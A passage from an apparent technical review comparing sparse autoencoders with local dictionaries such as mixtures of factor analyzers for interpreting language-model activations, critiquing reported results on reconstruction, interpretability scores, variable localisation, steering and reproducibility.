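Other recent designs also use several small dictionaries at once, but give each one a clearer role than a Switch expert has. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchical SAE with no separate gate. An ordinary TopK SAE selects 32 general atoms, and each one activates its own small dictionary of 16 or 64 more specific atoms, from which the model adds one.

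An atom for marriage, for example, gives access to a small dictionary with atoms for divorce and engagement, and an atom for the Bay Area gives access to one that includes Stanford. Each small dictionary has a subspace of four or eight dimensions. Its atoms describe variation within a concept, much as a local dictionary describes variation within a region. But the regions here overlap, since an activation belongs to 32 of them, and the general atoms can be used in all of them.

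Muchane and colleagues trained their SAE on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed the activations much better than a TopK SAE with the same number of general atoms, with little extra computation. However, it can use 64 vectors per activation, one general and one specific for each open dictionary, while the TopK SAE uses 32. The extra vectors probably account for some of the improvement.

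The evidence on redundancy is less affected by this difference. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight most active atoms at the end of each version. English and French versions shared an average of 3.8 of the eight atoms in the hierarchical SAE and 3.1 in the TopK SAE. The hierarchical SAE had more shared atoms for all six language pairs. It also had less absorption, in which a specific atom activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For instance, an atom for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" because an atom for snakes already covers the first letter.

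*Digging Deeper* (2026) keeps the same arrangement but lets each open dictionary contribute more than one atom. Dalili and Mahdavi drop the general atoms. Their Subspace-Aware SAE learns groups of atoms, uses a fixed number of groups for each activation, and penalizes groups that use more directions than necessary. In GPT-2, it had less absorption than an ordinary SAE at a matched budget, but its reconstructions were worse.

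Dalili and Mahdavi give the example of the months of the year, which lie on a ring in Mistral-7B's activations. One group held the whole ring, in calendar order. They selected eight groups that responded to the names of months, and two of these supplied 67% of the total activity. In an ordinary SAE, they selected 77 atoms in the same way, and the 12 most important supplied 28%. The difference is partly due to two of eight being a larger share than 12 of 77, so the intact ring is better evidence that a group can keep a concept together.

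### Experts inside language models

In the designs so far, researchers impose the experts on the activations. Bistras and Johnson instead used the experts already in a mixture-of-experts language model. Besides the shuffled control, they compared their dictionaries with a version that had the same 65,536 atoms but arranged them by rank, with one dictionary for the expert the gate ranked first, one for the expert it ranked second, and so on. The dictionaries matched to experts explained 51.8% of the variance, compared with 48.1% for those arranged by rank.

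So a more finely divided dictionary can outperform a coarser one of equal width, unlike in the Switch SAE experiments. But these activations are the outputs of 128 separate sub-networks, recorded before the model adds them up, so they come from different sources by construction. The dictionaries were also trained on only ten million tokens, and the wider ones might have done as well with more data. Bistras and Johnson did not measure duplication or test a learned gate with the same dictionaries.

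An expert in a language model seems to specialise in many narrow features rather than one broad subject. *RouterInterp* (2026) proposes this, and *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) also reports fine-grained specialisation that people can describe. Expert 0 in Scale SAE, with its plural nouns and fruits, would fit this pattern. If this pattern is general, the activations that an expert handles may form a collection of unrelated patches, and calling that collection a region would be misleading.

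Dividing the work among experts doesn't by itself make a model's activations easier to read either. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained small language models and scored how well a description of each coordinate of a layer's output fitted new examples. An ordinary model scored 0.375 and a standard mixture of experts 0.268. In a standard mixture, the selected experts all write to the same coordinates, so each coordinate mixes their contributions even if each expert is specialised. Limiting each expert to one coordinate of its own raised the score to 0.523, slightly above the 0.489 of an SAE trained on the ordinary model. The standard mixture was still the best at predicting text.

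Ordinary MLP layers may behave somewhat like mixtures of experts without being designed that way. Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, trained mixtures to imitate the middle MLP layer of three small models. For two of the models, a mixture could match an ordinary MLP with as few as one-eighth as many active neurons. The mixtures had almost no advantage when the inputs were random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. This kind of control, which Li and Sarwate's study lacks, shows here that real activations have structure that a single Gaussian cloud does not.

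The structure need not consist of regions, however. Each expert in these mixtures is a single neuron, and many are active at once. In Boix-Adsera's theoretical explanation, activations are sparse sums of nearly perpendicular atoms, and each expert handles one atom. The same idea motivates ordinary SAEs. The mixtures also worked best when some neurons were active for every input. For Pythia-70M, a mixture with 256 active neurons left 3.0% of the variance unexplained when the gate selected all of them, and 2.3% when half were always active.

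## Gaussian regions with their own axes of variation

Shafran and colleagues built their model around regions, whereas in autoencoders divided into experts the regions are a by-product of saving computation. Their model, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), describes the activations at one layer as a set of overlapping Gaussian clouds, each with its own centre and axes of variation. Ghahramani and Hinton described this kind of model in 1996, and Shafran and colleagues believe they are the first to apply it to language models. Their ICML 2026 paper reports that MFAs are easier to interpret than SAEs, better at locating variables inside a model, and usually better at steering it. In each comparison, the two methods also differed in ways other than their use of regions.

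### How the model describes an activation

An MFA treats each activation as the outcome of a random process. The process picks region k with probability π_k, draws a short list z of independent standard normal numbers, and computes

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

Here μ_k is the centroid, W_k holds the loadings, and the noise ε is independent across the entries of the activation. This gives the covariance W_kW_kᵀ + Ψ that the gate uses. The first term describes how entries vary together, and the diagonal matrix Ψ holds the noise variance of each entry.

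This separate noise term is the main difference between factor analysis and PCA. If one entry varies widely but independently of the others, PCA uses its first component for that entry. Factor analysis can assign the variation to Ψ and use its axes for entries that vary together.

Shafran and colleagues train the model as follows:

1. Run k-means on a random sample of 4 million activations and use the results as starting centroids.
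2. Give every region the same weight π_k, random loadings and a noise variance of 1.
3. Adjust all of these by gradient descent to raise the average of log [sum of π_k N(x; μ_k, W_kW_kᵀ + Ψ) over all regions], which is the log-probability the model gives to the training activations.

They also tried starting from randomly chosen activations, which is cheaper than k-means and converged slightly sooner, but the final fit was worse.

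To describe a new activation, the model computes each region's responsibility with Bayes' rule and then estimates the position within the region:

ẑ = (I + W_kᵀΨ⁻¹W_k)⁻¹ W_kᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μ_k)

Suppose a region has centroid (10, 0), a single loading (0, 3) and a noise variance of 1 in both entries. The activation (11, 4) differs from the centroid by (1, 4), so ẑ = (3 × 4)/(1 + 9) = 1.2 and the reconstruction is (10, 3.6). The second entry shrinks from 4 to 3.6 because noise makes up a tenth of the model's variance along that axis. The first entry returns to the centroid's value of 10 because the loading is zero in that entry.

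The description therefore has two parts, a centroid μ_k and a local offset W_kẑ. The full reconstruction is an average over all regions, weighted by responsibility. In practice, one region seems to account for nearly all of it, since Fel and colleagues found that keeping only the top region barely changed the variance explained and greatly shortened an MFA's descriptions.

### Why a single axis has no fixed meaning

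The training data determine the subspace that a region's loadings span, but not the loadings themselves. For example, the loadings (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) give a variance of 9 along the first entry and 1 along the second. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives (2.12, 0.71, 0) and (−2.12, 0.71, 0). Both pairs have the same covariance W_kW_kᵀ, so they give every activation the same probability and training doesn't favor either one. The model's random starting values determine which pair it learns.

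One could choose the axes by a convention, such as taking the directions of greatest variance within the region, which here are (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The axes would then be reproducible, but not necessarily meaningful.

Shafran and colleagues acknowledge the problem and treat the subspace as the unit of meaning, but many of their examples concern single loadings, and these often look sensible. In a Llama region for genres of fiction, moving activations along one loading promotes words like "sitcom" and "television", and along another, "detective" and "espionage". Another training run could find different loadings in the same subspace, perhaps with each one mixing television and espionage words. The examples are therefore better evidence that the subspace separates genres than that the model has a separate axis for each genre.

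### Broad and narrow regions

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 MFAs, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, on layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each MFA on 100 million activations from the Pile and gave every region ten loadings.

The number of regions understates the size of these models. Each region stores 11 vectors, so 8,000 regions need 88,000 and 32,000 regions need 352,000. The Gemma Scope SAEs in the comparisons have about 65,000 atoms and the Llama Scope SAEs about 131,000. (An SAE also stores an encoder row for every atom, whereas an MFA computes its encoder from the loadings and the noise, so by number of parameters the 8,000-region model is the smaller one.)

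To find out what the regions contain, the researchers sampled 50 regions from each MFA and had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini read 25 typical passages from each region. Some regions are narrow, covering one token or phrase such as "National" or "in", and others are broad, covering a theme such as films. Narrow regions become more common as the number of regions grows. They eventually outnumber broad ones in Gemma, but most regions in Llama are still broad even at 32,000.

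GPT-5-mini also labelled the two ends of each loading as semantic (about meaning) or syntactic (about form, such as capital letters or punctuation). Loadings in narrow regions were more often syntactic. The labels for loadings are less reliable than those for regions. Three people who labelled 29 regions agreed with each other and with GPT-5-mini every time. For 58 loadings, however, the average agreement between people was only 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

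The narrow regions may not be much of a discovery, because a table of the average activation for each common token would also have entries for "National" and "in", and making one doesn't require training a mixture. The broad regions are more interesting because they group different words by meaning.

Related regions tend to be close together. For example, one neighbourhood has separate regions for happiness, surprise and other emotions. A broad concept is therefore often spread over several regions, much as a curved concept is spread over several atoms of an SAE. But the mixture model gives each region's position, so one can find related regions by looking nearby.

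### What ten axes leave out

The paper's appendix compares reconstruction errors on 10 million activations from Wikipedia. The table gives the mean squared error per entry. Errors for different layers are on different scales, so they can only be compared within a row.

| Activations | SAE | k-means, 8,000 centroids | MFA, 1,000 regions | MFA, 8,000 regions | MFA, 32,000 regions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
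| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.265 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 4.595 | 6.622 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.074 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 |

Shafran and colleagues write that the SAEs have lower error in all settings, but their figures include two exceptions. At layer 18 of Gemma, the largest MFA has about 3% lower error than the SAE, but it uses more than five times as many vectors. At layer 8 of Llama, every MFA has far lower error than the SAE.

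The Llama exception is hard to believe. Even k-means with 1,000 centroids has an error of 0.007 there, less than a third of the SAE's. A working SAE with tens of thousands of atoms should easily beat 1,000 fixed points. More likely, the SAE was badly trained for this layer or the test fed it activations on the wrong scale. The other three rows are more informative, and the SAE usually has the lower error in them.

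The SAE has an advantage in squared error because its training directly reduces it, while MFA training raises the probability of the data. The MFA describes an activation more compactly, with one region and ten coordinates, whereas an SAE typically has dozens of active atoms. An SAE with an L0 that low would also have a larger error, but the comparison doesn't include one.

With equal numbers of regions, k-means has 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of the MFA, so the MFA's ten local axes remove only about 25% to 33% of the error that the centroids leave. Ten random directions would remove far less, but roughly 70% of the variation inside a region still lies outside the region's own subspace, and the model treats it as noise.

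This leftover variation weakens the idea that activations lie close to low-dimensional pieces. Some of it may be noise, or it may come from properties that the region doesn't capture, such as the tone of a passage when the region is about films. We would expect a large remainder if activations are sums of several concepts. Fel and colleagues found that an MFA never explained more than about 47% of the total variance in artificial data made of such sums.

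Every region has ten loadings whatever its dimension, but a region could in principle use fewer. If its activations varied in only three directions, three of the ten variances should stand out and the other seven should be close to zero. Shafran and colleagues have released the trained MFAs, so anyone could check how many axes each region uses. But the ten loadings leave so much variation unexplained that most regions probably use all ten, in which case their dimension could not be determined from these data.

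### The interpretability fraction

Shafran and colleagues introduce a score for how much of a description a person can understand. They write the reconstruction as a sum of vectors v_1, v_2 and so on, decide which ones are interpretable, and compute

interpretability fraction = (total length of the interpretable vectors) / (total length of all the vectors)

For an MFA, the vectors are the centroid and the local offset, while for an SAE there is one vector per active atom. If an MFA's centroid has length 80 and its offset 20, and only the centroid is interpretable, the score is 0.8. Using 50 activations per method, the researchers report an average score of 0.96 for MFAs with 8,000 regions and 0.29 for the SAEs.

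The gap is very large, but the tests for the two methods were different. For each SAE atom, a language model judged whether a ready-made description from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features, was semantically relevant to the specific token. A coherent atom can fail this test if its description is poor. It can also fail if it tracks grammar or helps predict the next word, since neither has to be semantically relevant to the current token.

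To judge the local offset of an MFA, graduate students compared the ten activations closest to a given activation within the region's subspace with the ten furthest away. The offset passed if the near group shared a concept that was absent or much weaker in the far group. The students did not need a description written in advance, so they could accept any pattern they noticed. The region's ten axes also passed or failed together, while each SAE atom had to pass separately.

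A fairer test would apply the same procedure to both methods. For example, the students could look at the activations whose SAE codes are most and least similar to a given code, and judge the whole code at once. An SAE might do very well on this test.

Using length as the weight also favours the MFA. Activations in a language model usually have a non-zero mean, and every centroid includes it. Suppose the mean has length 100, a region's centre is 20 away from it at a right angle, and the local offset has length 15. The centroid then has length 102, so if it is interpretable, the score is at least 0.87. With the mean removed, the minimum would be 0.57. SAEs generally keep the mean in a separate offset, which the formula leaves out.

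The spread in the reported MFA average, 0.96 ± 0.2, suggests that this matters. If the 0.2 is a standard deviation, it is about as large as it can be for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. Nearly every activation must then have scored close to 1 and a few close to 0, as would happen if the centroid made up almost all the length and the score depended on the centroid alone.

By this measure, plain k-means would probably do as well as an MFA, since it describes each activation with only a centroid. The score also doesn't account for reconstruction error or how specific a description is. The result supports the weaker claim that a reader can usually see why an activation belongs to its region, but it doesn't show that MFAs are three times as interpretable as SAEs.

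### Locating a variable inside the model

The localisation tests come from *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. They measure whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries a particular variable, such as a city's continent. The experimenter replaces that part with the corresponding part from another prompt and checks whether the language model's answer changes as it should. In this example, a successful swap changes the model's answer about the continent but not its answer about the language spoken in the city.

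Three of the variables (continent, language and country) come from a set of tasks called RAVEL. The fourth is the position of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions.

An unsupervised method such as PCA, an SAE or an MFA supplies the features. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) then uses labelled examples to choose which features to swap. In the table's DBM column, it chooses among the activation's ordinary entries instead. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a suitable subspace directly from the labelled examples. The figures are percentages.

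| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
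| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The MFA beats the SAE in all eight rows. Shafran and colleagues trained these MFAs on the benchmark's own training prompts, though, instead of using the large ones trained on the Pile. The new MFAs have 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for the multiple-choice questions. The SAEs are described as large-scale, which suggests they were ready-made and trained on general text. The work on medical and physics text showed that an SAE trained on matching text can do much better than a general one, so some of the MFA's lead may come from its training data. Shafran and colleagues also tried four combinations of MFA size and rank for each kind of task and report the best.

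As a control, reported in the appendix, Shafran and colleagues fitted a single factor analysis, with one centre and one set of axes for all the data. It scored the same as the MFA on RAVEL, so the MFA's lead on continents, languages and countries must come from something other than its regions, such as the training data, the separate treatment of noise or the small number of axes.

On the multiple-choice questions, the single factor analysis scored 35.0% for Gemma and 34.8% for Llama, while the MFA scored 80.2% and 70.5%. Shafran and colleagues take this as evidence that harder tasks need local structure, but the single factor analysis probably failed because it had too few axes. They gave it 25 or 50, the same number as one region of the mixture, while the whole mixture had thousands. PCA, which also has no regions, scored 77.9% and 74.3%, slightly below the MFA on Gemma and above it on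 Llama.

Another experiment allowed only the centroids to be swapped. For Gemma, the RAVEL scores hardly changed (86, 64 and 59), but accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 80% to 39%. The full MFA does best at layer 18 and scores between 36% and 47% at every earlier layer, so 39% means that the centroids carry practically nothing about the answer's position. This drop is the best evidence in the paper that the local axes matter. An answer's position has little to do with the question's subject, so a region defined by subject or wording would not reveal it.

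DAS beats the MFA in six of the eight rows, but it is no longer the strongest method. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods brought substantial improvements in locating variables in a competition using the same benchmark. Choosing a region is a non-linear step, so a mixture may have some of the same advantage over linear methods even if its regions don't correspond to anything natural.

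### Steering towards a region

Steering means changing activations while a model writes, so as to push the text towards a concept. With an MFA, the natural way is to move the activation part of the way to a centroid:

x → (1 − α)x + αμ_k

where α is between 0 and 1. With an SAE, one usually adds a multiple of an atom. Shafran and colleagues checked that each method did better with its own kind of change.

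The steering experiment tested 250 random centroids or atoms at each layer. The model continued the words "I think that" while being steered towards each one, and GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best steering strength. The MFAs' median score was roughly double the SAEs' on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, although the MFAs did poorly at layer 8 of Llama. Using more regions made no consistent difference.

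The MFA's lead over the SAE looks smaller in the preliminary check at layer 18 of Gemma, which used 100 different centroids and 100 different atoms. The average scores were 0.24 for the MFA and 0.195 for the SAE, with standard deviations of about 0.2, so the gap could easily be chance.

The two methods also had different target concepts. Each centroid had to promote the theme a language model had written for it, and each atom its Neuronpedia description. The MFAs may have had easier targets, because a broad theme such as films is easier to bring into an open-ended sentence than a narrow or badly described one.

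Two simpler approaches still did better overall. Prompting means asking the model to write about the concept, and ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from labelled examples. On Gemma, the MFAs expressed the concept as strongly as either, but their text was less fluent, with ratings of 0.84 to 0.90 compared with 1.01 for prompting.

In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) gave all methods the same targets: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week, and years. They trained their own 9,000-region MFAs on the Pile. For each concept, they chose the region whose responsibility was highest on text about the concept compared with other text, drew random points from that region, and moved activations towards them. For the SAEs, they chose up to 16 atoms that best predicted the concept and drew points from the subspace those atoms span.

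Their score runs from 0 to 2 and combines four ratings: whether the concept appears, how fluent the text is, whether it still follows the user's instruction, and how varied the examples of the concept are. The fourth column below gives the score of the best of five methods that fit one centre and a few axes to labelled examples of the concept.

| Model | MFA | SAE | Best single subspace | Prompting |
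| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.40 | 0.99 | 1.59 | 0.98 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.30 | 0.89 | 1.26 | 1.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 1.12 | 1.23 | 1.71 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.92 | 1.25 | 1.45 | 1.75 |

The MFA outperforms the SAE on the two smaller models but does worse on the two larger ones. Its results are also erratic. For days of the week, it scores between 1.34 and 1.55 on three of the models but only 0.32 on Llama.

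The SAE's subspace passes through the origin, so its points are not centred on typical activations for the concept. Appapogu and colleagues found that leaving out the centre lowers the score of every single-subspace method, so some of the MFA's lead on the smaller models probably comes from having a centroid. The MFA was also at a disadvantage because it had to cover each concept with one region, and Shafran and colleagues had found that concepts often extend over several neighbouring regions. Drawing points from a group of related regions might have helped the MFA, especially on the larger models.

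The single-subspace methods are stronger baselines for the MFA. One of them, ordinary factor analysis, is the same model as one region of an MFA but is fitted to labelled examples. It scored higher than the MFA on every model except Qwen. On Gemma-3-1B, the region learned from general text covered more cases outside the labelled examples for countries, where steering with it produced 65 new instances against 26 for factor analysis, but fewer for animals, plants and vehicles. Someone who knows which concept to look for can therefore usually do better without a mixture. An MFA is more useful for finding concepts that nobody has listed, which *MAxBench* does not test.

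## How to compare local dictionaries with a single sparse autoencoder

Mixtures of factor analyzers do better than SAEs on some tests and worse on others, partly because "better" can mean three different things. A local dictionary might reconstruct activations more accurately from a description of the same length, have parts that people understand more reliably, or have parts that are closer to what the language model uses. A method can have one of these advantages without the others. For example, PCA with all its components reconstructs activations perfectly but explains nothing, and k-means can sort activations into readable groups but still reconstruct them badly.

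### What each claim needs

A claim about accuracy needs the errors of both models on the same held-out activations, at equal description lengths.

Showing that one model is easier to understand requires readers to do the same task with both. For example, a reader could see the label of every part that a model uses for one token, then try to pick the token's passage out of ten. Both models would get the same number of words for their labels. The interpretability scores of Shafran and colleagues compare a whole region with single atoms, which this task would avoid. It would also penalize vague labels, since "films" doesn't help if all ten passages are about films.

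To test a claim about what the language model uses, researchers need to intervene by changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Appapogu and colleagues use steering to test whether a concept's representation is exclusive and complete. A representation of animals, for example, is exclusive if every point in it makes the model write about animals and nothing else, and complete if its points cover the full range of animals. They run these tests on both SAEs and mixtures, but don't describe matching the two in width or description length. The scores also depend on how they chose the atoms or the region for each concept.

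A common intervention is to remove one atom and measure how much the language model's predictions worsen. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that this test can be misleading. A few tokens, often including the first in a text, have embeddings with some enormous entries, called massive activations. Because of these entries, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lies along a single direction.

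Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (8, 0). An SAE can rebuild the activation from the atom (1, 0) with weight 8, or from the atoms (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) with weight 5 each. Removing one atom of the pair leaves (4, 3) or (4, −3), which adds an error in the second entry, where the activation is 0. In four models, removing only the part of an atom outside the dominant direction caused 88–100% of the damage of removing the whole atom. An atom can therefore look important because it cancels part of another atom. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 atoms that looked most important had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 random atoms.

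In a local model, it would make more sense to remove a region's whole subspace, because its individual axes are arbitrary.

### The length of a description

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats an SAE as a way of compressing activations and counts the bits needed to describe each activation. In its GPT-2 example, the SAE's description takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the activation itself (768 entries at 7 bits each).

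An SAE that uses 64 of its 16,384 atoms needs 14 bits to name each atom, because 2¹⁴ = 16,384, so naming all 64 in order takes 896 bits. The order doesn't matter, which saves log₂(64!), or 296 bits, and leaves 600. With 8 bits for each of the 64 coefficients, the full description takes 1,112 bits. By the same count, a mixture with 8,000 regions and ten axes in each needs 13 bits for the region and 80 for the ten coefficients, or 93 in total.

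The mixture's description is 12 times shorter, but it is usually less accurate. One way to put the two on equal terms is to add the bits needed to correct the extra error. If the error looks like Gaussian noise of the same size in every direction, reducing it from E to E* takes

(d/2) log₂(E/E*)

bits, where d is the number of entries in the activation. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304. If the mixture's error is 1.5 times the SAE's, the correction takes 674 bits and the mixture's total is 767, which is still shorter. If its error is twice the SAE's, the correction takes 1,152 bits and the total is 1,245, which is longer. The two break even at a ratio of about 1.85.

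The 8,000-region mixtures that Shafran and colleagues trained on Gemma had 1.02 and 1.5 times the SAE's error. By this estimate, they would give shorter descriptions if the SAEs had about 64 active atoms. The formula is biased against the mixture, since evenly spread Gaussian noise takes the most bits to correct. However, the estimate covers only one SAE setting. Using 32 atoms instead of 64 would save 526 bits, so the SAE's total would also fall if halving the atoms raised its error by less than about 37%.

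Fel and colleagues also count the bits needed to store the dictionary, divided by the number of tokens it describes. At 8 bits per entry, the mixture's 88,000 vectors take 1.6 billion bits and the SAE's 16,384 atoms take 0.3 billion. Over 100 million tokens, this adds only 16 and 3 bits per token. Over a million tokens, it adds about 1,620 and 300 bits per token, which eliminates the mixture's advantage.

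Much of the saving doesn't require regions. If the 16,384 atoms form blocks of four that switch on together, naming 16 blocks takes 148 bits, compared with 600 for naming their 64 atoms individually, and the blocks can come from anywhere in the dictionary.

### Errors along a whole curve

Larger dictionaries are usually more accurate. Fel and colleagues found that reconstruction of a vision model's activations improved with more blocks, more active blocks and larger blocks, so reconstruction alone could not rank their models. They therefore chose a target accuracy first, by degrading the activations step by step and checking when the vision model's performance suffered. Classifying images and marking out objects still worked with 20% of the variance lost, but estimating depth worked only up to a loss of about 10%. For a language model, one could set the target by measuring the rise in prediction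 loss.

Comparing the models at a single level of accuracy can still hide a reversal at another level. With ten axes per region, a mixture can't reduce the error outside those axes by making its coefficients more precise, whereas an SAE can keep adding atoms. The mixture could therefore have lower error when descriptions are short, and the SAE when they are long. Training both at many settings and plotting each model's lowest error against the number of bits would show whether this happens.

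Most studies match one quantity instead, and each choice can favour a different model:

- Equal width favours a single SAE, because every activation can use any of its atoms.
- Equal compute favours a divided dictionary such as the Switch SAE, which can afford many more atoms.
- Equal L0 favours whichever model stores more vectors, because unused vectors don't count. It also ignores the cost of naming them.

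Massive activations also distort the error. If a share w of the variance lies along the dominant direction and the SAE reconstructs that direction almost exactly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is 1/(1 − w) times the reported unexplained share. In GPT-2, where w is 97%, an SAE that explains 99.6% of the total variance leaves about 14% of the remaining variance unexplained. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an SAE that explains 99.96% of the total leaves 33% of the remainder unexplained. With 64 active atoms, Delisle and Tan's SAEs all left between 12% and 33% unexplained, so there is much more room for improvement than the near-perfect scores on the residual stream suggest.

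A few massive activations could make a model with regions look better than it is, because one centroid placed among them might account for most of the variance without describing anything about the text. They could also explain why 1,000 fixed points beat an SAE at layer 8 of Llama in Shafran and colleagues' experiments, if the SAE reconstructed those activations badly.

Leaving out the first token of each text solves the problem in some models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowers the share of the dominant direction from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%. It is safer to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. This reduced the SAE's remaining error by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the other models tested. A comparison should do this for both the SAE and the local dictionaries, and report the error outside the dominant direction.

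### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the true parts of a real activation, so researchers also test dictionaries on artificial data. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) built clusters of points to stand for concepts and checked which kinds of SAE could find them. They compared TopK with ReLU SAEs, which keep every positive score, and JumpReLU SAEs, which keep every score above a learned threshold.

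In both of these, the points that activate an atom all lie on one side of a flat boundary, which is a problem for a cluster near the origin with other clusters around or behind it. In the first experiment, the clusters lay in a plane, some near the origin and some further out. The researchers scored each atom by its F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the points activating it that belong to the cluster and the share of the cluster's points that activate it.

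The best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. An atom would score 0.5 if it were active on the right cluster and two others of the same size. TopK atoms, which compete with each other, have more flexible boundaries but did rather poorly on both clusters.

The second experiment, which is more relevant to strata, used five Gaussian clusters in 128 dimensions. The clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions but had similar total variance. TopK used the same number of atoms for every cluster. It explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, so the six-dimensional cluster needed k = 8 and the largest needed far more. ReLU and JumpReLU used more atoms for clusters of higher dimension, but at their less sparse settings,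 atoms from different clusters were often active together.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed SpaDE, which keeps a single dictionary but changes the encoder. Each atom has a prototype w_i, a point in activation space, and the code depends on the distances to these points:

z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − w₁‖², −λ‖x − w₂‖², …)

Sparsemax replaces a list of scores with the closest list of non-negative weights that add up to one. Unlike softmax, it can set a weight to exactly zero. Suppose the prototypes are at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and x is 0.4. The squared distances are 0.16, 0.36 and 6.76. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and if the atoms equal the prototypes, the output is 0.4, which equals x. With λ = 5, the nearest prototype gets all the weight and the output is 0, as in k-means.

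In the first experiment, SpaDE had atoms that scored 1 on both kinds of cluster, but it also split one cluster into two. In the second, the number of atoms it used for each cluster was close to the cluster's dimension, but only for one choice of settings. Distant activations use different atoms in SpaDE, so it gets some benefits of local dictionaries without a gate.

However, like the Gaussian mixture, it can average atoms but not add them freely. The clusters don't expose this weakness because each point belongs to exactly one, and Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts. They did not test a mixture of factor analyzers, which would probably have done very well on Gaussian clusters. It did worst on the sums of shapes that Fel and colleagues constructed. A test on artificial data mostly shows whether a model's assumptions match how the experimenters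 made the data, so a fair test of local and shared dictionaries would include both clusters and sums.

One experiment used activations from small transformers trained on sentences from an artificial grammar. The parts of speech formed clusters of different dimensions, measured by the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. TopK needed a different k for each part of speech. Some SpaDE atoms picked out parts of speech perfectly. This result is more convincing than the one from artificial clusters because the activations come from a trained network. But each word in the grammar has only one part of speech, so this test also favours models that assign each activation to a single cluster.

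### Repeating the training

If a dictionary's atoms reflect structure in the data, retraining it from different random starting values should produce them again. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained seven kinds of dictionary three times each on layer 9 of GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and on two vision models. They paired the atoms of two runs one to one and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. They also checked whether paired atoms had similar weights on the same text.

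In GPT-2, TopK SAEs scored an average of 0.77 for the atoms and 0.74 for the weights. The researchers' own method, ConSDL, scored 0.88 and 0.82. It has no encoder and searches for the best sparse code for each activation, which makes training about ten times slower for the widest dictionaries. So instability can come from the training method rather than from a lack of structure in the data. Delisle and Tan found the same when they added a small penalty on the weights to a TopK SAE for GPT-2. The share of the 50 most important atoms that recurred in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%.

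The parts of a dictionary that are stable across runs can still be wrong. Choi and colleagues made artificial activations from a known dictionary and trained the same seven methods on them. Methods that agreed more across runs generally recovered the true atoms better, with a correlation of 0.90. One exception was MP-SAE, which picks its atoms one at a time. When there were about 9,000 true atoms and some were much more common than others, two MP-SAE dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.61 to each other but only 0.19 to the true dictionary, hardly better than the roughly 0.15 of methods that recovered nothing. The weights of paired atoms were almost unrelated between runs (0.05), so comparing the weights too would have revealed the problem.

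The study also reports agreement between "regions", but it uses the word for groups of tokens rather than regions of activation space. Choi and colleagues sorted the 96 tokens of one passage into ten such groups according to their ConSDL codes, separately for each of three training runs on Pythia-160M. They compared the runs using the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how many pairs of tokens are together in both groupings or apart in both. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The three comparisons gave 0.83, 0.65 and 0.74, and a similar test on one image gave 0.97 or 0.98 each time.

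This is decent agreement for language, but it comes from a single passage. The researchers also left out the first token because its very large activation would have formed its own group.

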